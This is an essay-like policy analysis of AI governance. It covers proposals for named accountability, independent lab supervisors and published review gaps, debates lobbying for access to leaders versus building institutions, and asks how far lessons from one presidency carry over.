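- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An analyst would accept an answer only if it included a named person, a date, a number that someone else could measure, and a way to stop that somebody had used or tested. If nobody had yet used or tested one, the answer could honestly say so instead. This standard would expose many vague commitments. For instance, a company that promised to pause for "as long as is necessary" would also have to say who could order the pause.

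The first proposed measure is to name a person responsible for every consequential decision and to record the evidence and any objections beforehand. Each AI agent would also have a named owner and would stop on a set date unless someone renewed it. The second is to place an independent supervisor in each laboratory who could stop certain actions, such as a training run above a set size. All the laboratories would pay into a common fund for these supervisors, so that no laboratory paid its own supervisor. The third is to publish how long each new model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. A growing gap between the two would be a warning that companies were leaving problems unresolved.

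A laboratory could publish its answers and figures on its own, but it would need a contract to give an outsider the power to stop it, and a law to make that power last. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the limits on training and release take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed. This fits the assurance game well, because no company would have to slow down until enough of its rivals were bound too. The proposal doesn't solve the antitrust problem that Amodei raised, so the laboratories would probably still want the government's approval.

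The evidence that these measures would work is mostly analogy. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected 50 older mechanisms, from juries to stock exchange circuit breakers, and concluded that nearly all began as a single rule. They chose the examples as illustrations, and people are more likely to remember mechanisms that lasted than ones that failed, so the list can't show how often mechanisms that begin this way succeed. They discuss some failures, such as the collapse of Credit Suisse in 2023 under a supervisor with broad powers. They acknowledge that a contract would not bind unwilling companies, and that supervisors would depend on the laboratories for access and expertise. Three of the researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may have a financial interest in the idea.

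### Access or institutions

People who want to change AI policy disagree about where to focus their effort. Some favor seeking access to leaders and their advisers, while others favor building institutions by drafting laws, training evaluators or funding research.

The best argument for access to leaders is speed. Officials who could reach Trump revived the June 2026 order within two weeks, while Congress passed no general AI law all year. Access also matters for legislation, because someone has to persuade a committee chairman or a governor.

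Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025), in *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, give some support to this strategy. They sent personalised questionnaires to 12 decision-makers in government, business, universities and civil society, and present the answers as anonymous portraits. Most respondents felt able to change their organisations, especially during an upheaval. One respondent, a senator, relies on interest groups to understand the many subjects he deals with. He asks each group who disagrees with it, and discounts the views of any group that leaves out a major objection. This suggests that giving an honest account of the other side can help campaigners keep their access.

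The study cannot show that access changes policy, because it has only 12 participants, all working in North America or Europe, and reports how much power they feel they have rather than what they achieved. The text contains just ten portraits, including one of a public servant who declined to answer most of the questions. Nearly all of those who answered said that outsiders could contact them, but few regularly dealt with interest groups. Mackenzie and colleagues end with five hypotheses for others to test, including that informal methods are gaining influence as formal ones fall behind and that informal influence remains elitist. If both are right, access is becoming more valuable to the few people who have it, and advice to seek access is becoming less useful to everyone else.

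The case for institutions is that they keep working after a friendly leader leaves or changes their mind, and that they can help people who will never meet a president. Wallsten wants an independent research institution to study questions such as whether companies' safety frameworks actually restrain them. Its findings would be available to officials of any party, though they might take years to produce.

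A rough calculation shows why both sides can be right. Suppose a campaign for an executive order has a 30% chance of success and the order would last two years, which gives 0.6 years of the policy on average. A campaign for a statute might have a 10% chance and take two years, but the law would last for 15, or 1.5 years on average. The statute is the better choice over the long run, but it provides nothing in the first two years. Someone who expects the worst danger within that time should seek access to the leader.

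The strategies also overlap. Anthropic used its access to Congress to circulate its own bill, which was an attempt to build an institution. The draft let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. People with access can design weak institutions as well as strong ones, so campaigners who care about the rules still need someone to take part when others draft them.

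Those who do have access to a leader are often best off asking for a procedure instead of a favourable decision. For example, a company could ask the White House to publish its testing framework, and not just to approve the company's next model. The company would gain less that week, but it could still cite the framework after its contact there had left.

### Generalising from one presidency

Much of the evidence about phone calls and sudden reversals comes from Trump's second term. Trump is unusual in having first taken office without government experience and in how readily he deals with chief executives himself. An analyst who designed every rule to restrain him might be preparing for a kind of president the country won't have again.

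The objection is right about presidents' habits, since a chief executive's last-minute call would probably matter less to a president who followed the usual drafting process. It is less persuasive about their powers, because the next president will inherit both the export-control power that officials used against Anthropic and the precedent for using it. With better paperwork, a more orderly president could use that power more effectively.

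An analyst can partly address the problem by repeating the four questions for a president with very different habits. The more the advice changes, the more it depended on Trump. Advice about which adviser to call changes completely, while the case for early judicial review stays much the same for both A and B. This doesn't prevent every mistake, because the analyst's idea of a normal president may also be out of date. Trump's successor may have watched him decide AI policy by phone and concluded that it works.
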